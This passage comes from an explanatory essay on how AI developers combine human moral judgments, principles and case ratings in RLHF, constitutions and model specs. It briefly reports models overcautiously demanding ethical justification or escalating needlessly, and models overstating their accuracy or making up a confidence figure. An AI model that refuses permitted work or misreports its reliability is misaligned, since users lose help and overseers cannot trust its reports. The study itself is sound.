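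Small technical decisions can also change which answer wins. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. A would then win both of its comparisons and get the highest score, so here the step determines whether the chatbot recommends a lie.

Near-duplicate answers can also change the result, and language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer. If the raters see four versions of A and split evenly when comparing any two of them, each version has a Borda score of 54% and C has 52%, so A wins even though no rater has changed their mind about the nurse.

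Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. Developers have to decide how to measure closeness, which is difficult for moral questions because opposite statements, such as "he is coming" and "he is not coming", can differ by only one word.

Real reward models also lack a separate score for every response, because they have to use one set of parameters to score responses they have never seen. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some reward models can therefore rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

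### Disagreement that comparisons hide

A comparison also doesn't record how much a rater cares. Raters might split evenly on one prompt because nobody minds which answer the chatbot gives, and on another because each half strongly opposes the other's choice. One comparison from each rater can't distinguish these situations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can, under certain assumptions, and that the time a rater takes to choose may also help. Asking raters the same question again might help too, since indifferent raters should change their answers more often.

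Some newer methods do not use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to give responses that raters prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time. In the nurse's case, it would choose A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. But majority preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If the three majorities are equally large, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

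Halpern and colleagues compare how badly Nash learning and RLHF can serve raters on average. They use η for how reliably raters choose the response they like more. When η is large, the best possible policy could, in the worst case, satisfy raters about η/2 times as well as Nash learning does. For RLHF with no limit on how far training can move the model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio lower than η/2. RLHF may do much better than its worst case with ordinary prompts.

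Developers can also fit several reward models so that their combined choices match the share of raters who favor each response. A chatbot can then present several answers or alternate between them. These methods represent disagreement more accurately, but developers still have to decide when users should get different answers to the same moral question.

### How much raters disagree

If raters mostly agree, it matters little how RLHF combines their ratings. Halpern and colleagues say that standard methods have worked well on tasks with such agreement, but that people from different backgrounds and cultures often disagree about what a model should do.

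OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides some evidence about value-laden prompts. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the best response might be a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI had produced three of the four responses to represent different opinions about how to answer.

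OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public document about how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. All of these prompts were specific, so the subject seems to have affected agreement even when people judged individual cases.

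Different levels of agreement among participants could produce the same 80% figure. Suppose it refers to pairs of responses, so that guessing would produce 50%. If 80% of people preferred the same response in each pair, a ranking that always matched the majority would agree with people 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people would then agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The figure would also be 80% if everyone agreed and the ranking was wrong about a fifth of the pairs.

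It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the document. A useful control would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the written principles would explain little of the agreement.

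RLHF also depends on who the raters are. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, partly in the hope of benefiting from the wisdom of the crowd, whereas OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Selecting raters this way probably makes ratings more consistent, but it also makes the raters more likely to share any bias the researchers have.

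### How a constitution replaces raters

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles in two stages. A language model first criticizes and revises its own responses in light of a principle. Later, it compares pairs of responses and judges which fits a principle better, and developers use these comparisons instead of human ones for further training. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model uses only one principle from the list at a time but is trained on each one many times.

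The method therefore needs no explicit ranking of the principles, but it can give them weights that nobody chose. As with the four versions of answer A, the result depends on how many times the same idea appears. Suppose two principles on a list favor sparing the dying man distress, one favors honesty, and each is equally likely to come up. The judgments about the nurse's question will favor sparing him distress two thirds of the time. If someone split the honesty principle into two, the judgments would divide evenly.

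The best argument for written principles is that people can read and object to them. When a rater picks one of two responses, the choice doesn't record her reasons or how she weighed them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public document helps people tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a mistake. It adds that more intelligent models will still need such a document, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make. The company says that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide for itself what that meant, and people would have nothing more definite to debate.

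This argument concerns accountability, and it would hold even if people judged cases better than principles, because others can more easily notice a bad principle if a company publishes it.

Developers can get principles from the public instead of writing them themselves. In 2024, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues presented Collective Constitutional AI, a method for aligning a language model with such principles. The project's 21 starting principles included being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. Many people could accept all of these and still disagree about the nurse, because the principles don't specify whether a comforting lie is kind or cruel.

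### Who decides when principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues tested how often those 21 principles determine which of two responses is better. They used two public datasets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF about avoiding harm. For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o consider each principle separately and judge whether one response fit it better or neither did.

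They sorted the pairs by how these 21 judgments related to each other:

- *Conflict*: at least one principle favored each response.
- *Consensus*: at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favored either response.

The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. They don't settle all of the rest, because raters are free to choose either response when no principle favors one. A pair counts as consensus even if only one principle favors a response and the other 20 favor neither.

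Even when there was consensus, people chose the other response in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because a rater may have cared about something that wasn't on the list, or GPT-4o may have misjudged which response fit a principle. GPT-4o's own choices departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because the consensus consisted of its own judgments.

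If the departures were noise, a reward model trained on many choices should average most of them out. Two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained departed from the consensus in about 22% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 13% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. These rates are only somewhat lower than the human ones, so most of the departures seem to follow a pattern that the reward models learned. But reward models also make their own mistakes, and the pattern could reflect either a shared bias or a good reason that the principles omit.

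Buyl and colleagues then counted how often people chose the response favored by each of two conflicting principles, and used these counts to rank all the principles. In HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came last. No principle took priority in every conflict. Helpfulness might rank higher in other data, since this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

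The ranking of principles also depended on which question raters answered. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people judged which response was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. When Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by the safety judgments instead of the overall preferences, 32% of the pairs of principles switched order.

They used the same measure to compare AI models with people. A score of 0% means that a model ranked the principles in the same order as people did, and a random order would average 50%:

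| Who judged the responses | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, but training the language models with them didn't bring those models' priorities any closer to people's. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a language model. They tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, but RLHF mainly changes what a model writes. A model could write the kind of response people prefer and still fail to pick it out when asked. The study also used small, older models,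 so the result may not apply to current ones.

Buyl and colleagues expect that making principles more specific would reduce conflict between them but leave more pairs of responses in which no principle favors either one. A rule against lying to dying patients about their relatives, for example, would rarely conflict with other rules, but it would also rarely apply. A developer could add rules to cover the gaps, but these would create new conflicts.

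### Ambiguous rules

Even one principle can be hard to apply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI says people could interpret this in many ways, which would lead them to rank the same responses differently. The principle might cover both a request for a persuasive essay and a request for a thousand personalized political messages.

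OpenAI describes several ways of reducing this problem. One is to give each rule and instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for an insulting joke about himself, but he can't override the safety rules by asking for help with a bomb. This settles conflicts between levels, but not whether honesty or kindness matters more when both have the same authority.

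The Model Spec lists considerations to balance and gives short examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses, mostly for hard cases near the boundary between the two. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. It is acceptable for the model to write the plan, but not to insist that the user first justify the business ethically. A reader who knew only that the model should assume good intentions might not have drawn the line there. So even a document of principles relies on judgments about cases to explain what the principles mean.

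OpenAI also reports that its staff can often reach a real consensus, especially when they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Sidgwick expected the opposite, because he thought people agree on moral rules only while the rules are vague. This might be because OpenAI's staff discuss each disagreement, while Sidgwick was describing what people think without discussion. But the staff all work for one company and have to produce a document, so they also have reasons to compromise. OpenAI gives no figures on how often they agree, and people outside the company might not accept the same precise rules.

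### Cases as precedents

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose collecting judgments about cases for AI systems to use as precedents alongside general principles. Like the casuists, they want people to reason from clearer cases to new ones. They illustrate the process with legal advice:

1. They collected 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what legal strategy to adopt.
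2. They held workshops with 20 legal experts, who identified the facts that affect which kind of response is appropriate. For the game company, these included whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data.
3. They used GPT-4 to write new versions of each question by varying one of these facts. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company.
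4. Members of the public rate five kinds of response to each question, from a refusal to a detailed answer, for how appropriate and how harmful they are. They can also correct the questions.

Using judged cases as precedents keeps some of the advantages of RLHF, because people can judge described cases without having to define good advice. It also makes their judgments easier to inspect than a reward score. Feng and colleagues add that a model doesn't have to be trained on the precedents, so different communities could use their own with the same model.

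Feng and colleagues think that cases make weak precedents if they lack important details or if people have no firm view about the right response. The first problem suggests that specificity can increase agreement. If one rater imagines that the game company's advertisers collect children's data and another imagines that they don't, the two may disagree about the original question but agree about all three of the more detailed versions. Comparing agreement on the original questions with agreement on the new versions would test the gradient claim well, because each new version mainly adds a single fact.

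However, a repository that leaves out cases on which people have no firm view will contain few precedents for the hardest questions. An AI system also has to decide which precedent a new case resembles, as the casuists did, and more precedents would help only if some were close to the new case.

### Revising principles against cases

OpenAI used its 2025 survey to revise general rules in light of case judgments. Participants didn't review the Model Spec itself, so the company had to infer from their rankings which changes they would want. It tried two methods:

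- *Automated*: a reasoning model looked for disagreements between participants and the ranking based on the Model Spec. It proposed changes to the rules, and OpenAI's system kept those that increased agreement.
- *Led by a researcher*: a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the explanations supported each change.

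The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, they inferred that participants would want the model to consider an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But the company expects that relying on a researcher will not work well with many more participants.

The automated method resembles one half of reflective equilibrium, because it uses case judgments to correct principles but never the reverse. If participants shared a prejudice against some group, the method would favor a rule that matched the prejudice, because that rule would increase agreement.

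OpenAI's staff considered principles again when they reviewed the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, but refused or deferred proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual responses without considering wider effects, such as people using a permissive rule for mass manipulation.

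A verdict on a single act may not carry over to a policy, as Brock observed about ethics commissions, and this is a good reason not to turn ratings directly into rules. Someone can reasonably approve of one political message written for retired teachers but oppose a system that writes millions of messages for different groups. A developer who saw only their rating of the message would infer the wrong rule.

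However, OpenAI itself decided which principles should override the participants' judgments. It acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and that it would need to do so to know whether it had understood them. If it had shown them each proposed rule together with the cases the rule would change, they could have chosen which judgment to revise, and the process would have been much closer to reflective equilibrium.

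### Fair terms among people who disagree

If people disagree deeply about morality, perhaps developers should use their feedback to find fair terms for living with an AI system instead of treating it as evidence about what is morally true. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment partly as establishing fair principles for incorporating people's different values, an idea for which they cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, among others.

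On this view, a rater is more like a voter with a stake in the result than a witness who may be mistaken. The 40 raters who rejected the comforting lie would not be making random errors, so developers shouldn't expect the disagreement to average out if they ask more people. The jury theorem would also be irrelevant, because what matters is whether the people on each side can accept how the developer treated their views.

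The gradient claim would then be about legitimacy. If nearly everyone accepts a principle but only 60% accept a particular answer, the developer has wider support for using the principle than for giving the answer. This seems to favor constitutions, but even a principle that everyone supports may give a developer less legitimacy than it appears to. People who accept a vague principle haven't accepted every way of applying it, and whoever applies it may impose a view that many of them reject. Buyl and colleagues worry about this because raters and models can decide conflicts between principles without anyone noticing.

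Judging whether an answer is fair also requires different information than judging whether it is accurate. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average benefit is 2 either way, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first. If people choose whichever answer benefits them more, they will split evenly between the two, so you can't tell from their choices which answer is more equal. Developers who want a fair outcome therefore have to find out how much each answer benefits each person.

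They can also avoid some disagreements by letting users choose. OpenAI says that it doesn't want to judge moral questions on everyone's behalf, and that it lets users and developers change many of its models' defaults. This works well for choices that mainly affect the user, such as how blunt the model should be, but less well in the nurse's case, because the decision affects the dying man, who isn't using the chatbot.

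The fairness view is strongest where reasonable people would still disagree after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Many questions to AI systems aren't like this. If 60% of raters prefer a response because they wrongly believe that a drug is safe, the response is dangerous however fairly the developer counted their votes. Raters can also share a prejudice, as slaveholders did, against people who took no part in the rating, and those people will still be treated badly even if every rater's vote counts equally.

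The claim that some terms are fair is also a moral judgment, and people can be wrong about it. They may agree that an AI system should treat everyone's views fairly but disagree about whether that means giving the majority's answer, a compromise or a different answer for each group. In the nurse's case, these approaches would lead a developer to A, C or a mixture of the two. Developers who give up on finding the right answer about the lie still have to decide which of these approaches is right.

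## How to weight general and specific feedback

An AI system that learns from both principles and case ratings needs a way to combine them when they disagree. If one kind of judgment is more reliable, it should count for more, and there is a standard statistical rule for how much more. The rule applies when both judgments estimate the same quantity, so using it assumes that raters are trying to get something right rather than voting for what they want.

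Take two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with standard errors (typical errors) of σ₁ and σ₂. The rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, which is its standard error squared:

combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

An estimate with twice the standard error of another therefore gets a quarter of the weight. If their errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, this weighting gives their average the smallest possible error variance.

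### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. People rate how permissible it is for the nurse to tell the dying man that his son is on the way, on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible). The system predicts a rating of 20 from the principles people accept about lying and kindness. The standard error of this prediction is 20, because the ratings of acts that the principles treat alike can differ by about that much.

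Twenty-five raters then read the case and give it an average rating of 60, with a sampling error of 10. They are about as divided as the scale allows, since 15 answers of 100 and 10 answers of 0 would give the same sampling error. The error variance is 400 for the earlier estimate and 100 for the average rating, so the ratings get 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 52.

The raters may also share a bias. Sympathy for the dying man could make them too lenient, or a dislike of dishonest nurses could make them too strict. If the developer can't tell which way the bias goes but thinks it has a standard deviation of 30, the error variance of the ratings rises from 100 to 1,000 (10² + 30²), and the combined estimate falls to about 31.

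Adding more raters hardly helps. With 2,500 raters, the sampling error falls to 1, but the variance from the bias is still 900, so the estimate rises only to about 32. Without the bias, their ratings would get nearly all the weight, and the estimate would be 59.9.

| Case ratings | Weight on the ratings | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 raters, no shared bias | 80% | 52 | 9 |
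| 25 raters, possible bias in the ratings | 29% | 31 | 17 |
| 2,500 raters, possible bias in the ratings | 31% | 32 | 17 |
| 25 raters, same possible bias in the ratings and the principles | 80% | 52 | 31 |

In the last row, the errors are not independent. If one prejudice pushes people's principles and their case ratings equally far in the same direction, giving the ratings less weight doesn't remove it. The best weights are then the same as with no bias, although the result is much less certain. To justify the discount, a developer therefore has to show that bias affects case judgments *more* than it affects principles, not just that case judgments are often biased. The gradient claim would have to establish this difference.

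Standard RLHF has no such discount. Halpern and colleagues point out that it treats disagreement only as noise. This in effect sets the shared bias to zero, so a developer who collects more ratings becomes more confident in them even if the raters lean the same way.

### How to measure the gradient

Developers could estimate how reliability changes with specificity instead of assuming it. One way is to write ladders of questions, in which each question adds a fact to the one before. Researchers would start from a random sample of real decisions, so that their choice of cases doesn't create the gradient, and remove facts from each case to get the more general questions. The nurse's case would give a ladder like this:

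| Step | Is it wrong… | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to lie? | |
| 2 | to lie to a patient? | Who hears the lie |
| 3 | to lie to a dying patient in order to comfort him? | A conflict between honesty and kindness |
| 4 | for a nurse to tell a dying man that his son is on the way, when the son is not coming? | What the lie is and who tells it |
| 5 | for a nurse called Ruth to tell him this on a Tuesday in March? | Irrelevant facts |

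Everyone should answer on the same scale. Each person should see only one step of a given ladder, so that an answer about lying in general doesn't influence the answer about the nurse. Researchers would then measure several kinds of error at every step.

Asking the same people again after a week measures the noise in their answers, while varying the wording measures the error that comes from how the question is phrased. Adding raters doesn't reduce the wording error if they all read the same text. Suppose the average rating varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. Using a single wording then adds 100 to the error variance, however many people answer. Using ten wordings, each shown to a tenth of the raters, adds only 10.

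Comparing quick answers with considered ones can reveal some shared bias. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to answer within ten seconds, and the other half to write down the considerations on each side and answer the next day. The assignment has to be random because people who choose their own pace may take longer over questions they find hard. If the average considered answer differs from the average quick one by 5 points on general questions and 20 points on specific ones, people's first reactions to specific cases probably share larger errors than their first reactions to general principles. The comparison misses any prejudice that survives reflection, so it will tend to underestimate the bias.

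Another approach uses the gaps between the ratings the principles predict and the average ratings. With the standard errors in the invented example and no shared bias, the squared gap should average about 500 (400 + 100) over many cases. If it averages 1,400, the extra 900 corresponds to a bias with a standard deviation of 30. But the extra variance could come from either the principles or the ratings. As with Bill in Universe A, we can't tell from a conflict between two judgments which one is wrong.

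If general judgments are more reliable, people's errors should grow at every step of the ladder, including the last, which adds no relevant facts. If case judgments are more reliable, errors should be largest at the first, most general step and shrink as people learn the facts. Reflection should also change people's answers about lying in general more than their answers about the nurse. If neither level is inherently more reliable, errors should jump at step 3, which introduces the conflict, and change little at the other steps.

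Huemer's view predicts instead that mid-level judgments are the least reliable. "Lying is wrong" is already a mid-level judgment, so researchers would have to add more abstract questions above step 1 to test this.

A single ladder can't separate the effects of specificity and conflict, because both increase between steps 2 and 3. Researchers should compare it with ladders without a conflict, such as one that ends with returning a particular umbrella to its owner. They can also vary the conflict while holding specificity fixed, as Keswani and colleagues in effect did by listing the same eight features for every pair of kidney patients.

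### When a system should ask or abstain

A combined estimate can hide disagreement. If 15 of the nurse's raters answer 100 and 10 answer 0, an estimate of 52 matches nobody's view. When raters are this divided, a system could report the spread of views, ask someone for further judgment, or decline to decide.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for when an AI system should hand a decision to a person. If the system acts, its expected cost is the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a mistake. If it asks, it pays the cost of the person's time. It should therefore ask whenever its chance of being right is below

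1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the system should act without asking only when it is more than 75% confident. In the invented example, suppose that a true value above 50 means the lie is permissible, and that errors follow a bell curve. With no shared bias, the estimate of 52 gives a 59% chance that the lie is permissible, so the system should ask. With the possible bias, the estimate of 31 gives an 86% chance that the lie is wrong, so the system should act without asking. Oddly, the system consults people less when the developer is less sure of the raters' judgments.

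The rule also assumes that the person's answer is correct. For the nurse's question, the system may ask one of the 15 or one of the 10. Asking makes a human responsible for the decision, which may be a good enough reason to do it, but it doesn't make the answer much more likely to be right. Asking many more people of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Asking a few people who have been lied to at a relative's deathbed might be more informative, because they are less likely to share the other raters' bias.

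DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about matters such as loans and hotel bookings. Some models acted even when they were likely to be right only slightly more than half the time, while others nearly always asked instead. In about two thirds of the comparisons, a model's behavior implied that it overestimated its own accuracy. Training one model to calculate the expected costs made its decisions almost perfect when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and about 84% of its decisions were right. So a model can easily learn to calculate expected costs, but someone has to supply its likely accuracy, which nobody knows for contested moral questions.

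### Indecision in people and language models

People often prefer not to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. One group of 62 people could answer that a coin flip should decide, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

In the first group, about 30% of answers were coin flips (275 of 930). The more popular patient in each pair received 581 answers and the other patient 74. In the second group, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. There are two obvious ways to recover this figure from the first group's answers, but neither works:

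| How to count the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| First group, leaving out coin flips | 89% |
| First group, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Second group, with no coin flips allowed | 83% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient had people been forced to choose. Many people who wanted a coin flip therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but thought that preference shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

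McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose between them overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin when they can. A model trained only on the forced choices would give one drink a week a lot of weight, although most people think it shouldn't settle the question. RLHF could distort a reward model in the same way when raters must pick the better of two responses.

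*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers to 14 of these choices with human answers. When they had to choose, people went against the majority in 17.3% of answers and the models in 0.2–6.2%, depending on the model. When a coin flip was available, people used it widely and the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference.

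The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training four smaller models on people's answers, including their coin flips. These smaller models learned that people are often undecided and began to choose coin flips, but they did not learn which choices people are undecided about. More than 60% of their coin flips were for choices that the person had been willing to make, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person wanted a coin flip.

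The original models' decisiveness isn't a mistake in itself. If 83% of people favor one patient, a system that always picks her matches 83% of their judgments. A system that imitates the spread of opinion by picking her 83% of the time matches only 72% on average (0.83² + 0.17²), and it treats identical patients differently for no reason. It is better to report the spread of opinion than to imitate it. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing users several plausible answers with their frequencies, and recording when a system defers so that others can review it.

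Dickerson and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B never chose a coin flip at either the lowest or the highest randomness setting. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the same model tended to hand decisions to a human even when its prediction was likely to be right. Predicting loan approvals is very different from allocating kidneys, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's apparent confidence may depend on what it can do instead of deciding.

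What a system should do also depends on why people are undecided. McElfresh and colleagues found that no single explanation fitted everyone. Some people seemed to want a coin flip when the patients were too similar, and others when both were deserving. A coin flip is reasonable when two claims are equal, but if people hesitate because they lack a fact, the system should find it out. Declining to decide isn't always possible, since somebody has to get the kidney. If a chatbot refuses to advise the nurse, she will still have to say something when the man asks about his son.

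### How weighting can go wrong

Discounting case judgments can give too little weight to people who have noticed a harm that the principles don't cover. Suppose a man with dementia asks every morning where his wife is, though she died years ago. Based on principles about honesty, we would predict a rating of 90 for telling him the truth. Twenty-five carers give it an average of 20, because he forgets by the next day and grieves each time as if he were hearing it for the first time. With the same standard errors as before, the combined estimate is 34 without the discount for bias and 70 with it. Even 2,500 carers could lower the discounted estimate only to about 68.

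The carers are probably emotional, but their distress may be how they noticed the harm, so it may be a poor reason for a developer to discount their answers. Their answers count for even less if only two of the 25 raters have cared for someone with dementia, because averaging dilutes them before the discount applies.

Collecting reasons as well as ratings would help. Anyone can assess a reason like "He forgets and has to grieve again", and if people accept it, the developer can write an exception into the principle. The prediction of 90 would then fall, and the carers would have influenced the result without needing a large weight. Reasons would also make it easier to tell a prejudice from an insight, since a rating of 20 alone could reflect either.

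The other danger is that the developer's estimate of the bias decides the outcome. In the nurse's case, the combined estimate falls below 50 if the assumed bias has a standard deviation above about 6 points. A developer who doesn't want chatbots to recommend lies could choose 10, get an estimate of 47, and describe the result as what the public's judgments imply. Few people could show that 10 was the wrong number. The developer can also choose the standard error of the principles, and doubling it to 40 raises the estimate with the larger bias from 31 to 45.

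This is the same kind of discretion that developers have when principles conflict, but it is harder to see because it looks like a technical setting. Developers could limit it by fixing the bias estimate before they see the ratings and by publishing the verdict for a range of estimates. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, as it does for the nurse, the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the system should present it to users as contested.
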